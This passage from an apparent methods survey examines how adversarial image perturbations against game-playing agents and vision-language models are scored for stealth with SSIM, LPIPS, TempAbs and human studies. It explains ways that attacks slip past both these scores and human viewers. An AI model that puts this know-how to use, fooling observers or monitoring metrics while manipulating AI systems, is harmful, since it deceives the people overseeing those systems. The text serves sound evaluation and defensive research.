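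The window's size and weighting determine how much each pixel's surroundings affect its SSIM score. A common choice is an 11 × 11 pixel window with Gaussian weights, which give the centre more influence than the edges. This window spans 13% of the width of an 84-pixel-wide frame but about 2% of the width of a 512-pixel-wide photograph (own arithmetic).

Resizing also affects the score. Some software shrinks images before scoring them, and agents often receive shrunken frames. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels cancels part of the noise and raises the patch's score from 0.09 to 0.29. Averaging 4 × 4 blocks raises it to 0.62 (own arithmetic). Researchers should score frames at the size their chosen observer sees, which for a person may differ from the size the agent receives.

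*Understanding SSIM* notes that nobody defined which colour space the index should use. Some software converts both images to grey first, and some scores the red, green and blue channels separately and averages the results. If random noise on a flat patch moves red by 24 levels and green by 12 in the opposite direction, the two changes almost cancel in the usual conversion to grey. The grey version therefore scores 1.00, while the average over the three channels is 0.46 (own arithmetic). An evaluation that uses grey images could miss a change that is only in colour.

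The last choice is which frames to average. If an attack leaves a fifth of the frames unchanged and the paper includes them, an average of 0.50 on the attacked frames becomes 0.60 over the episode (own arithmetic). Guo and colleagues average only over examples that fooled the classifier. Attacks that succeed on different images are then scored on different images, which favors an attack that succeeds mainly on textured ones.

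Anyone who reports SSIM should therefore state the software and version, constants, data range, window, image size, colour handling and which frames were averaged. They should also state whether they scored the frames after rounding and clipping the pixel values, since an agent would receive the rounded and clipped frames. The mean alone does not show the false ball or the occasional badly damaged frame, so it helps to also report the spread over frames, the lowest score, and a map of the local scores for a few examples.

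### LPIPS

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, describe the calculation behind LPIPS, which dates from 2018. Both images pass through a network already trained to classify pictures, usually one called AlexNet or VGG. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions, with a list of feature values at each position. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to more complex patterns. LPIPS takes the features from several layers and computes

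LPIPS(x, y) = Σ over layers j of the average, over positions, of ‖wⱼ ⊙ (fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(y))‖²,

where fⱼ(x) is the list of features at one position in layer j, and wⱼ is a list of weights that multiplies the features one by one. The usual software also scales each list of features to unit length before taking the difference. Identical images score 0, and higher values mean less similar images.

The developers fitted the LPIPS weights to human judgements. People saw a reference picture and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the reference. Comparing two visible distortions doesn't test whether someone would notice an attack at all. LPIPS values also depend on the network, so researchers should report which one they used, along with the image size and pixel scaling.

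SSIM and LPIPS can disagree because they respond to different properties of a perturbation. On a flat patch, SSIM depends only on the mean and variance of the change, so random speckle of ±24 and a checkerboard of ±24 both score 0.09 (own arithmetic). LPIPS compares the features of a neural network, which respond to the arrangement of the pixels, so it can score the two patterns differently. That network is an image classifier, so LPIPS is also vulnerable to small adversarial changes, as classifiers are.

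### Scores from three recent studies

Three recent studies report both scores for attacks on photographs or realistic generated images. None of them involves an agent, but they use the same kind of perturbation as attacks on agents.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a collection for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures by altering 24,000 images, each 256 × 256 pixels, at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. As the budget rose, the average SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 to 0.47, and the average LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 to 0.40. Scores also varied widely between images with the same budget, with standard deviations at 16/255 of 0.12 for SSIM and 0.13 for LPIPS. The researchers decline to call any of these changes imperceptible and say that better scores support only a claim of lower measured distortion.

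*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) attacks a different kind of detector, which passes a picture through an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) and treats a very accurate copy as a sign that the picture is AI-generated. One version of the attack changes the picture's compressed form as much as possible. The other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the altered picture and its rebuilt copy. At a budget of 3/255, both versions made the detectors no better than guessing and had an SSIM of about 0.96, but the LPIPS between the clean and altered pictures was about 0.24 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

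The small budget largely explains why SSIM could not separate the two versions. Random noise of ±3 has a variance of 9, much smaller than SSIM's constant C₂ of 58.5, so it scores 0.87 on a flat grey patch and higher wherever there is texture (own arithmetic). An attack with this budget can hardly score badly on SSIM, except in very dark areas. The second version's higher LPIPS is also unsurprising, since that attack uses LPIPS in its objective. The authors conclude from these scores that the first version is "reasonably imperceptible" and the second more apparent. Their ranking depends on LPIPS because the SSIM scores are tied.

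In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) alter photographs to stop people from turning them into fake videos. Part of their method works in a colour space that separates brightness from colour, and changes only the colour. Compared with five earlier methods at the same budget of 16/255, their method has the lowest SSIM (0.80) but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). They argue that SSIM and PSNR penalise colour changes that people hardly notice.

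This is plausible, since people are generally less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness, and a score averaged over red, green and blue ignores that difference. But Vu and colleagues support the argument with similarity scores rather than a test on people. Their method also has a second stage that alters broad patterns across the image in all three channels, which can change brightness, so the low SSIM may come partly from changes that people would notice.

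| Study and attack | ε | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Demchenko and colleagues, compressed form | 3/255 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Demchenko and colleagues, LPIPS objective | 3/255 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Vu and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An LPIPS of 0.24 appears twice in the table, once with an SSIM of 0.63 and once with 0.96. The attack with the LPIPS objective reaches almost the same LPIPS as the RAID images at 32/255, with less than a tenth of the budget. The studies used different pictures and image sizes, and perhaps different versions of LPIPS, so these comparisons don't show which images look more altered. But a fixed cut-off, such as calling any attack with an LPIPS below 0.25 stealthy, would put very different perturbations in the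 same class.

### Attacks on the scores themselves

An image-similarity score is calculated from the pixels, so an attacker can search for small pixel changes that alter the score a lot. Ghildyal and Liu tested this with sets of three pictures, each containing a reference and two distorted versions. In every set, all the people asked had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then altered that version until the other one scored as more similar. No pixel could change by more than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 3.8 levels out of 255 (own arithmetic).

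Where a score had originally agreed with people, the attack reversed its choice in 24% of cases for the L2 norm, 54% for SSIM, 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet and 88% for LPIPS with VGG. Changing a single pixel reversed the choice of LPIPS with AlexNet in 82% of cases, compared with 18% for SSIM. The pictures were only 64 × 64 pixels, so a single pixel had more influence than it would in a large photograph. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see, but did not ask a new group of people to judge the altered pictures.

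Ghazanfari and colleagues also raised LPIPS scores with small changes. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05 and looked for the changes that moved the network's features furthest. Nearly all the altered pictures had an LPIPS above 0.5, which earlier work had treated as visible to people. The researchers describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is about 13 levels out of 255 (own arithmetic), which is more than the smallest budget in RAID. Their alternative score, R-LPIPS, uses weights trained on attacked pictures. It stayed well below 0.5 on the same pictures, and also when they attacked R-LPIPS itself.

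All these attacks make similar images score as different, so a high LPIPS doesn't prove that a change is visible. In the recent attack by Demchenko and colleagues, the perturbation may have inflated the score in this way. An author who wants to claim stealth has the opposite incentive, to make a visible change score as a small one. The false ball is a visible change that gets such a score from SSIM without any optimisation.

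Some attacks use LPIPS in the search itself. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe methods that look for the most harmful image whose LPIPS distance from the original stays under a set limit, instead of limiting pixel changes. A low LPIPS from such an attack shows only that the search respected its limit. It isn't independent evidence that the change is hard to see, and the search may have favoured changes to which LPIPS is insensitive. The same problem arises when an author tries many settings and publishes the one with the best SSIM.

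A paper should therefore say whether the attack, or the choice of its settings, used the score it reports as evidence of stealth. Adding a score that the attack did not use is a better check, but different scores share some weaknesses. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 pictures they had altered to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet, strengthened the alterations, and tested other scores on them. The attack reversed 43% of the originally correct judgments for LPIPS with VGG and 26% for SSIM, although it had used neither score.

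## Testing image-similarity scores against human observers

An image-similarity score can substitute for human observers only if it ranks attacks by how noticeable people find them. The threshold beyond which changes become visible must also stay the same across images, attacks and viewing conditions. Finally, the score must remain accurate when attackers choose their perturbations to score well on it.

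Researchers seldom check whether image-similarity scores match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

### The case for SSIM

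Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, argue for replacing pixel norms with SSIM. In one of their examples, two attacks each alter a handwritten 3 until a classifier misreads it. The perturbations are almost the same size by three norms (their L2 norms are 2.69 and 2.67). One attack nearly destroys the digit, leaving an image with an SSIM of 0.39, while the other leaves a readable 3 with an SSIM of 0.58.

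They also used SSIM to find ruined images automatically. On small colour photographs, they judged that a score of about 0.7 was enough to keep the subject recognisable. They then improved an existing 20-step attack by keeping the successful image with the highest SSIM from any step. This change raised the attack's success rate by about 6–11% when they required an SSIM of at least 0.8.

These results support SSIM as a filter for badly damaged images, but not as a measure of stealth. Hameed and György relied on their own inspection of the pictures and had no participants. They mostly asked whether the subject was still recognisable, a much lower standard than whether a viewer would notice a change. They concede that the changes were "not truly imperceptible" even at an SSIM of 0.95 or more. They also found that colour photographs scored higher than handwritten digits even with larger perturbations,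 so a cut-off chosen on one set of pictures would not suit the other.

### The point at which people notice

Sen and colleagues measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can see. Online participants saw a 299 × 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Each press of the right arrow key made a perturbation one step stronger, and the left arrow key undid a step. Participants submitted the picture as soon as it looked different from the original, and could go back to the original at any time.

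Each photograph had ten perturbations. Eight of them moved chosen colour values, from a single value to all 268,203, towards the middle of the brightness scale. The altered pixels formed a box, lay scattered, or covered the animal's eyes. The other two perturbations followed the directions of well-known attacks on classifiers, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many. Four further trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and the researchers kept only the 42 of the 68 participants who responded at the right point in all four.

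The just-noticeable versions of a photograph were at different distances from the original, whereas they would all be about equally distant if people judged by a pixel norm. On the cat, the median participant noticed a large box when its values had changed by 12 levels, but a small box only at 35 levels, so no single L∞ budget marks the limit of visibility. Another comparison rules out every pixel norm. Two perturbations each changed 288 red values by equal amounts, so at any given strength they are the same size under all norms. The median participant noticed the change at 37 levels when it was around the cat's eyes, and at 62 levels when it was scattered over the picture.

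SSIM failed a similar test, because changes that were equally hard to see got different scores. On the panda, SSIM scores differed significantly between just-noticeable FGSM images and just-noticeable images in which every value had moved towards the middle (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹). The median participant noticed FGSM when it changed each value by about 4 levels on average, and noticed the shift towards the middle at 9.5 levels. The SSIM formula may explain the difference in scores, because on a smooth grey patch of brightness 100, random noise of ±4 scores 0.79 but an even shift of 9.5 scores 0.996 (own arithmetic).

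Such differences also mean that SSIM can rank changes in the wrong order. Suppose one kind of change becomes visible when SSIM falls to 0.99, and another kind only when it falls to 0.80. A change of the first kind that scores 0.98 would be visible, while a change of the second kind that scores 0.85 would not. Ranking them by SSIM would still rate the visible change as stealthier.

Only a perfect score would pass a test this strict, so Sen and colleagues also asked which score came closest. They divided each score by the score between the original photograph and a black image, then compared how much the results varied across the just-noticeable images. The 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the pixel changes, varied least, and SSIM varied more. This comparison deserves little weight because squaring a score can reduce its variation without improving its agreement with people. Suppose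 a score places two just-noticeable images at 4% and 6% of the distance to black, a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Squaring the score keeps all images in the same order, but the two values become 0.16% and 0.36%, and the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points (own arithmetic).

The experiment did not test LPIPS, but it included a distance based on the last hidden layer of an image classifier, which did badly. On the macaw, the median distance of just-noticeable images was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. The gap is unsurprising, because the researchers computed the PGD perturbation against that same classifier, and an attack works by shifting the network's internal features.

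### Same or different?

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested LPIPS on seven attacks at three strengths each. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for a second, then said whether the pictures were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants also saw pairs of identical pictures and called 4.1% of them different.

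The table shows how often they called the original and altered pictures different.

| What the attack limits | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change (2, 4 or 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 norm | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Change to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial distortion | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS, first search method (PPGD) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
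| LPIPS, second search method (LPA) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these percentages with the average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet as the underlying network, higher than with any other network they tried. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than the L2 norm. They plot the correlation for SSIM but do not state its value.

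A correlation of 0.94 is strong evidence that LPIPS broadly follows human judgement, but the study's design makes a high correlation easier to reach. Strengthening an attack tends to increase both its LPIPS distance and its visibility, so even a crude score would show some correlation. Averaging over many pictures also removes the differences between individual pictures, which matter when setting a threshold for a single image.

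If the correlation covers all 21 combinations in the table, a straight-line prediction from LPIPS would typically miss the percentage by about 7 points (own arithmetic). That is accurate enough to distinguish an attack that people notice half the time from one they notice a tenth of the time. But errors matter most for the weak attacks. Five of the seven lie between 6% and 8%, close to the 4.1% for identical pairs, so an error of 7 points is too large to show that an attack belongs in that group.

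The two experiments also suggest that thresholds depend on viewing conditions. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, participants called only 11% of pairs different when no pixel changed by more than 4 levels. In Sen and colleagues' study, the median participant noticed FGSM on the panda at about that strength. The pictures and attacks differed, which may explain part of the gap. But the blank screen in Laidlaw's study probably mattered too, because it hides the flicker people see when one picture directly replaces another. Sen's participants could also take as long as they liked.

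### Attackers who optimise the score

The last two rows of the table come from attacks that limit LPIPS instead of pixel changes. At a limit of 0.5, participants called 9% of the pairs different for PPGD and 27% for LPA. At the same limit, LPA also succeeded more often against a classifier trained to resist such attacks, at 98.4% compared with 68.6% for PPGD. Doubling the limit for PPGD raised the share of pairs called different to 25%, still slightly below LPA's 27% at the lower limit.

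Some of this gap may arise because PPGD uses less of its allowed distance. Either way, readers cannot judge how visible the attack is from a stated LPIPS limit. The limits are also specific to this study. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the learned weights and take a square root, so their 0.5 is not the same as an LPIPS of 0.5 from the usual software.

The evidence for SSIM comes from attacks that Hameed and György designed to keep the score high. Against the most resistant of three classifiers, only 0.65% of their successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 4.5% for an attack that penalises pixel norms. An attack that optimises SSIM should score well on it whether or not its images look better. Hameed and György thought their images did look better, but ratings from people who did not know which attack had produced each image would have been more convincing.

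An attacker can exploit SSIM without a sophisticated search. As the false ball example showed, adding a small, obvious object to an otherwise unchanged frame can keep the average score close to 1. SSIM therefore fails the third requirement as well as the first two. LPIPS does better on ranking, but it has no established threshold for invisibility, and attackers can optimise against it too.

### The claim that a 4% loss is invisible

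Some papers nevertheless use a fixed SSIM threshold. In *Adversarial Embedding*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2019) use adversarial perturbations to hide messages in pictures. They state that people cannot perceive a perturbation with an SSIM loss below 4% (a score above 0.96) and may begin to notice small perturbations between 4% and 8%. They attribute these figures to an earlier work but do not describe the pictures, distortions or viewing conditions behind them, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold applies to adversarial noise or to the 32 × 32 pixel pictures they used.

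The threshold is unlikely to hold in general. The large box on the cat covered 101 × 101 pixels, and the median participant noticed it at 12 levels. If a box of the same size and strength were placed on a plain grey picture of brightness 100, its edges should be at least as easy to see. Yet with the same 7 × 7 windows that Sen and colleagues used, the picture would score at least 0.988, a loss of no more than 1.2%. The threshold can also fail in the other direction. Random noise of ±2 on a flat patch lowers the score by 6.4% (both losses are this report's own calculations). But in the same-or-different study, participants called only 7% of pairs different when pixels changed by up to 2 levels, not far above the rate for identical pairs.

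The pictures in *Adversarial Embedding* do not meet the threshold, with average SSIM losses of 6.02% for one hidden message and 8.98% for another. Ghamizi and colleagues still conclude that the changes are acceptable to human viewers, partly because the LPIPS distance was only about 30% of that caused by ordinary JPEG compression. They describe the perturbation as three times less noticeable than the compression. A ratio of LPIPS values cannot support that, because a third of the distance need not mean that a third as many people would notice. The paper's only evidence on human perception is these two scores, with no test on people.

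A threshold from another paper is useful only if it comes from an experiment with people, and only for similar perturbations, picture sizes and viewing conditions. An author who cites one should state all of these.

### Comparing one attack with another

Recent work on attacks against commercial AI systems still relies mainly on pixel norms. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, alter photographs so that models that answer questions about pictures describe something that isn't there. Their main tests allow each pixel to change by up to 16 levels. They report the L1 and L2 norms of eight attacks under the heading of imperceptibility. The average change is 0.030 for their earlier M-Attack, 0.038 for the new M-Attack-V2 and 0.059 for an older attack called SSA-CWA. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 8, 10 and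 15 levels (own arithmetic), so attacks with the same 16-level limit can change an image by very different amounts.

Zhao and colleagues also ran what they call a small human study, and conclude from it that M-Attack-V2 is visually comparable to M-Attack. The comparison is reasonable, since a stronger attack might have been more conspicuous, but it doesn't show that people would miss the changes, because both attacks could be easy to see. Testing that requires comparing altered pictures with clean ones.

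A person may also notice an attack by reading the victim model's whole response, without looking at the picture. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes pointed out suspicious artefacts in an altered picture and then gave the answer the attacker wanted.

### Observers without the original

A person watching an agent at work rarely has the clean frames for comparison. The study by Franzmeyer and colleagues comes closer to this situation than the experiments on photographs. Its participants flagged 34.2% of clean clips and 32.4% of clips under the learned, or illusory, attack. They also flagged 81.4% of clips under a conventional attack, labelled SA-MDP and based on the framework of Zhang and colleagues, which shows that they were paying attention and could recognise an attack when it was visible.

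Detection rates alone mix two things: how well people can tell attacked clips from clean ones, and how willing they are to call anything suspicious. The sensitivity index d′ separates them:

d′ = z(share of attacked clips flagged) − z(share of clean clips flagged),

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people flag attacked and clean clips equally often. The figures give about 1.30 for the conventional attack and −0.05 for the illusory one (own arithmetic).

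A more cautious group with the same d′ of 1.30 might flag only 10% of the clean clips. It would then flag about 51% of the conventional attacks instead of 81%. The attack would look much stealthier in a paper that reported only the detection rate, even though this group could tell attacked clips from clean ones just as well as the original group.

Raw detection rates can also mislead for the photographs. Participants called 39% of pairs different when pixels could change by 8 levels, but only 4.1% of identical pairs. The same formula therefore gives a d′ of about 1.46 (own arithmetic), slightly higher than for the attack that people flagged 81.4% of the time. The tasks are not strictly comparable, and the usual correction for a same-or-different task would raise the photograph figure further.

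### No difference found is not equivalence

The illusory attack may still have been detectable despite a d′ of −0.05, because a small study can miss a real difference. Suppose the two percentages came from 100 independent judgements each. The 95% interval for the observed difference of −1.8 percentage points would then run from about −15 to 11 points (own arithmetic). That range includes no difference, but it also includes people flagging attacked clips up to 11 points more often than clean ones.

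Showing that two rates are practically the same requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would still count as unimportant, and concludes that the rates are equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. If the true rate is p for both clean and attacked clips, a study with an 80% chance of passing needs about

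n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

judgements of each type of clip. With p = 0.342 and a margin of 10 points, n is about 385. Halving the margin to 5 points raises it to about 1,540 (own arithmetic).

These judgements must be independent, but repeated answers from one person are not, because some people find almost everything suspicious and others almost nothing. If each participant judges m clips of a type, and the correlation between their answers is r, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 clips each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 1,118 judgements of each type, or 56 participants (own arithmetic). Having everyone judge both clean and attacked clips usually reduces this number, because a generally suspicious person flags more of both, and much of that effect cancels out when the two rates are subtracted.

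### How to run a human study

1. Choose the observer and set a matching task. To represent somebody who has the original, show the clean and altered pictures together or in turn, and ask whether they differ. To represent somebody who doesn't, show one picture or clip and ask whether anything looks wrong. In the second case, never show a participant both versions of the same scene, because the clean one then serves as a reference.

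2. Show participants what normal looks like, and tell them that some items may contain alterations, but not what kind. This makes them more alert than ordinary viewers. If they still miss the attack, the evidence for stealth is stronger. If they catch it, an unprepared viewer might not have.

3. Mix clean and altered items in random order, in roughly equal numbers. Put the clean ones through the same resizing, rounding and compression, or participants may learn to recognise the processing instead of the attack. Include random noise with the same budget to see whether the attack is any more visible than ordinary interference. Also include an attack that is easy to see, since a failure to notice the subtle one means little if participants miss the obvious one too.

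4. Fix the viewing conditions and report them: the type of screen, the size of the picture, the exposure time, the frame rate, and whether participants can replay a clip. An 84 × 84 frame is only about 2.2 cm wide on a screen with 96 pixels per inch (own arithmetic), so most studies will need to enlarge it. Use the same enlargement method as the display that a real observer would watch, because smoothing can hide noise.

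5. Set the margin, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. A pilot study can estimate how often people flag clean items and how much participants differ. Allow for exclusions as well. Sen and colleagues dropped 26 of their 68 participants, and at that rate a study that needs 56 usable participants must recruit 91 (own arithmetic).

6. Report the percentage flagged for both clean and altered items, d′, and an interval for the difference. Analyse the answers with a method that allows for differences between participants and between scenes, such as a mixed-effects logistic regression, instead of treating every answer as independent. Claim equivalence only if the interval lies within the margin.

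7. Calculate SSIM and LPIPS for the same items and check whether either score ranks the attacks as the participants did. A score that does so could help to screen similar attacks on the same task, but test it on people again if the game, the display or the attacker's objective changes.

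## Measuring stealth across a sequence of frames

A viewer may find an attacked episode odd even if each frame looks normal on its own, because the viewer expects each frame to follow from the one before. Suppose an attack alternates between making a grey screen one level brighter and one level darker. No single frame looks altered, but the screen may visibly flicker.

An attack can be noticeable across frames in three ways. The perturbation can flicker, it can start or stop suddenly, or the altered observations can contradict the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine how one state leads to the next. TempAbs measures only flicker, and imperfectly.

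### Calculating TempAbs

Wang and colleagues define TempAbs as

TempAbs = 1 / [(T − t₀ − 1) × HWC] × Σ ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₁, summed from t = t₀ + 1 to T − 1.

Here δₜ is the perturbation at step t, t₀ is the last step before the attack, T is the last step of the episode, and HWC is the number of colour values in a frame (height × width × channels). The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all those values. The score is the average number of levels by which the perturbation changes from one frame to the next. In the tests, t₀ is 200 and T is 1,000, so there are 800 attacked frames with 799 changes between them. With a budget of 24 levels, the score can range from 0 to 48.

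A fixed pattern of ±24 scores 0, while shifting the whole screen alternately by +24 and −24 scores 48. If the attacker instead brightens the whole screen by 24 levels in only one frame out of every 50, each flash causes a change of 24 when it appears and another when it disappears, so 16 flashes score 768/799, or about 0.96. An attack with a single flash would score 0.06 (own arithmetic, assuming that no flash falls on the first or last attacked frame).

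On Pong, four of the six attacks that Wang and colleagues compared scored between 4.0 and 17.2. TempAbs would therefore rate the flashing screen as much smoother than those attacks, even though it would flash more than once a second at 60 frames per second. Even very short flashes can be visible. In *Recognizing Words and Reading Sentences with Microsecond Flash Displays*, people recognised 97% of five-letter words shown in repeated, extremely brief flashes, though the researchers had made the flashes bright enough to read.

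Averaging over the whole frame also hides small objects. If the perturbation in an 8 × 8 patch of a 64 × 64 frame alternates between +24 and −24, the score is only 0.75 (own arithmetic). A high score can also be misleading. If an attacker showed the agent every frame one step late, the perturbation would change whenever something moved, but the sequence would look like a normal recording of the game.

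### Frame rate, display and contrast

TempAbs ignores the frequency of flicker, which affects whether people see it. *elaTCSF* (Cai, Bozorgian et al., 2025) measured how well 16 people detected faint flicker on a large television. Sensitivity peaked at about 8 cycles per second (8 Hz) and was higher for larger flickering areas. The paper extends a display-industry formula for the lowest contrast at which people detect flicker, where contrast is the size of the brightness variation divided by the average brightness. The original formula gives a threshold of about 0.6% at 7.5 Hz and 3.7% at 30 Hz (own arithmetic).

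The grey screen in the earlier example alternates between one level brighter and one level darker. Around a pixel value of 100 on a standard sRGB screen, the contrast is about 2.1%. At 60 frames per second, switching on every frame produces flicker at 30 Hz, where this contrast is below the visibility threshold. Holding each level for four frames lowers the frequency to 7.5 Hz, where the same contrast is more than three times the threshold. But TempAbs falls from 2 to 0.5 (own arithmetic), so the visible flicker scores as smoother.

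Atari agents usually act on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, so they receive 15 observations per second. If an attack reverses its perturbation at every observation, someone watching those observations in real time sees flicker at 7.5 Hz, close to the peak of human sensitivity. A researcher who plays the saved observations back at 60 frames per second raises the flicker to 30 Hz and may conclude that nobody would see it.

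Brightness also affects whether people see flicker. *Peripheral Flicker Fusion at High Luminance* describes the Ferry–Porter law, under which the highest frequency at which people see flicker rises with the logarithm of the light's brightness. A clip that looks steady on a dim laptop may visibly flicker on a bright monitor.

The formula that Cai and colleagues extend does not cover fine patterns, which many perturbations contain. Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, showed ten people a projected image that was bright on one half and black on the other, alternating rapidly with its inverse. Viewers stopped seeing flicker in uniform light at about 65 Hz, but the median viewer saw it around the image's edge between bright and black up to about 500 Hz. The researchers think that quick, unconscious eye movements across the edge caused this, and blurring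 the edge made the two people they tested less sensitive to the flicker. Their image had far more contrast than a perturbation of 24 levels, so 500 Hz is not a limit for adversarial noise. But evaluators can't assume a patterned perturbation is invisible because it alternates faster than 65 Hz.

The screen can also add flicker. Cai and colleagues produced their flicker by switching the television between 30 and 120 refreshes per second, which slightly changed its brightness even though the picture stayed the same. A human study should therefore fix the screen's refresh rate as well as the clips' frame rate.

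### Flicker in attacks on video

Researchers who attack video classifiers, which label the action in a clip, have measured flicker for some years. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that adds a single colour shift to each whole frame, so three numbers per frame define it. The paper reports "thickness", the average size of the shift, and "roughness", its average absolute change between frames. Roughness is essentially TempAbs as a percentage of the pixel range, except that it also counts the change from the last frame back to the first.

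In one example, Pony and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on a clip of a person juggling. The version that minimised thickness had an average shift of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. The version that minimised roughness had a shift of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They judge the second version less noticeable, although its average shift is 2.5 times as large (own arithmetic). This supports measuring temporal change separately from size, but the evidence is the researchers' own judgement of one clip, which they chose because it was hard to attack.

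They also carried out the attack in a real room, using a colour-changing light bulb. The version designed to work on any scene was visible, but they suggest that people might see the flicker without connecting it to an attack. This is plausible in a room with a faulty lamp, but less so in a video game whose background never changes, where a noticeable flicker is more likely to seem suspicious.

An attack can be called "temporal" even if its perturbations don't change smoothly between frames. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* describes a neural network that bases each perturbation on earlier ones to do more damage. The attack limits the L2 norm of each perturbation but doesn't separately limit the change from one perturbation to the next, so two successive perturbations can differ by up to twice the limit.

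### Sudden starts and stops

The TempAbs sum starts with the change from the first attacked frame to the second, so it omits the change from the last clean frame to the first attacked one. A fixed pattern of ±24 shifts every value by 24 levels when the attack starts, but still scores 0. Including that shift would raise the score only to 0.03 when averaged over 800 changes (own arithmetic). Papers need to report the change at the onset separately, along with the change at the end of any attack that stops before the episode does.

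Averaging absolute changes also fails to distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones. Instead of flashing, the attacker could brighten the screen by one level per frame to +24, then darken it at the same rate. The total change is 48 levels, the same as for a flash, so repeating this slow swell every 50 frames also gives a TempAbs of 0.96. Squaring the changes before adding them gives 1,152 for each flash but only 48 for each swell (own arithmetic). Pony and colleagues use squared changes when they optimise their attack, along with a term that penalises spikes, but the roughness they report uses absolute changes.

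People might still notice the swell, since 24 levels is a large change in brightness. But they could mistake it for a change in lighting, whereas a one-frame flash looks more like a fault.

### Attacks at selected moments

Some attackers leave most frames unaltered. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. At each step they calculate

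c = (probability of the agent's most likely action) − (probability of its least likely action)

and alter the frame only if c reaches a chosen threshold. In Pong, this rule picks out critical states such as the ball's arrival at the paddle. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step.

Lin and colleagues argue that an attack on every step is more likely to be detected, but they do not test this. Their argument is reasonable when evidence accumulates across frames. If each altered frame independently adds 0.02 nats of evidence, altering 250 frames instead of 1,000 cuts the total from 20 nats to 5 (own arithmetic). But 5 nats could still be enough for a detector, and a single frame that could never occur in normal play might be enough by itself.

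The number of altered frames measures exposure, or how many opportunities an observer has to notice something, but not how visible each alteration is. Altering fewer frames can even make an attack easier to see. A fixed pattern of ±24 on every frame doesn't flicker, but the same pattern on every fourth frame switches on and off 15 times a second at 60 frames per second, which raises its TempAbs from 0 to about 12 (own arithmetic). Pony and colleagues avoid sparse attacks because, they argue, an unnatural pattern of isolated changes helps people notice them. The arrangement of the altered frames also matters. A perturbation on 250 frames starts and stops once if the frames are consecutive, but 250 times if they are all isolated.

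Later work used the number of attacked steps as a stealth score. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) train a second agent to decide at each step whether to attack. Part of its reward is the share of attacks that change the victim's action minus the share of steps attacked, with both shares rounded down to one decimal place. The penalty is therefore zero whether the agent attacks 1% or 9% of steps. The calculation doesn't include the size of the perturbation, so replacing one frame in 20 with a black screen would get the best possible stealth score.

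Li and colleagues also point out that earlier methods use nearly opposite rules for when to attack. Some attack when the agent strongly prefers one action, aiming to do the most damage. Others try to stay hidden by attacking when the agent values its actions almost equally, presumably because an unusual choice then stands out less. The second rule makes the agent's behaviour less suspicious but doesn't make the altered frame harder to see.

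### Checking frames against a prediction

Neither TempAbs nor the number of altered frames shows whether a sequence obeys the environment's dynamics. To test this, an evaluator can train a model f on clean episodes to predict the next observation from the observations so far and the agent's latest action. The one-step prediction error is then

eₜ₊₁ = d(õₜ₊₁, f(õ₁, …, õₜ, aₜ)),

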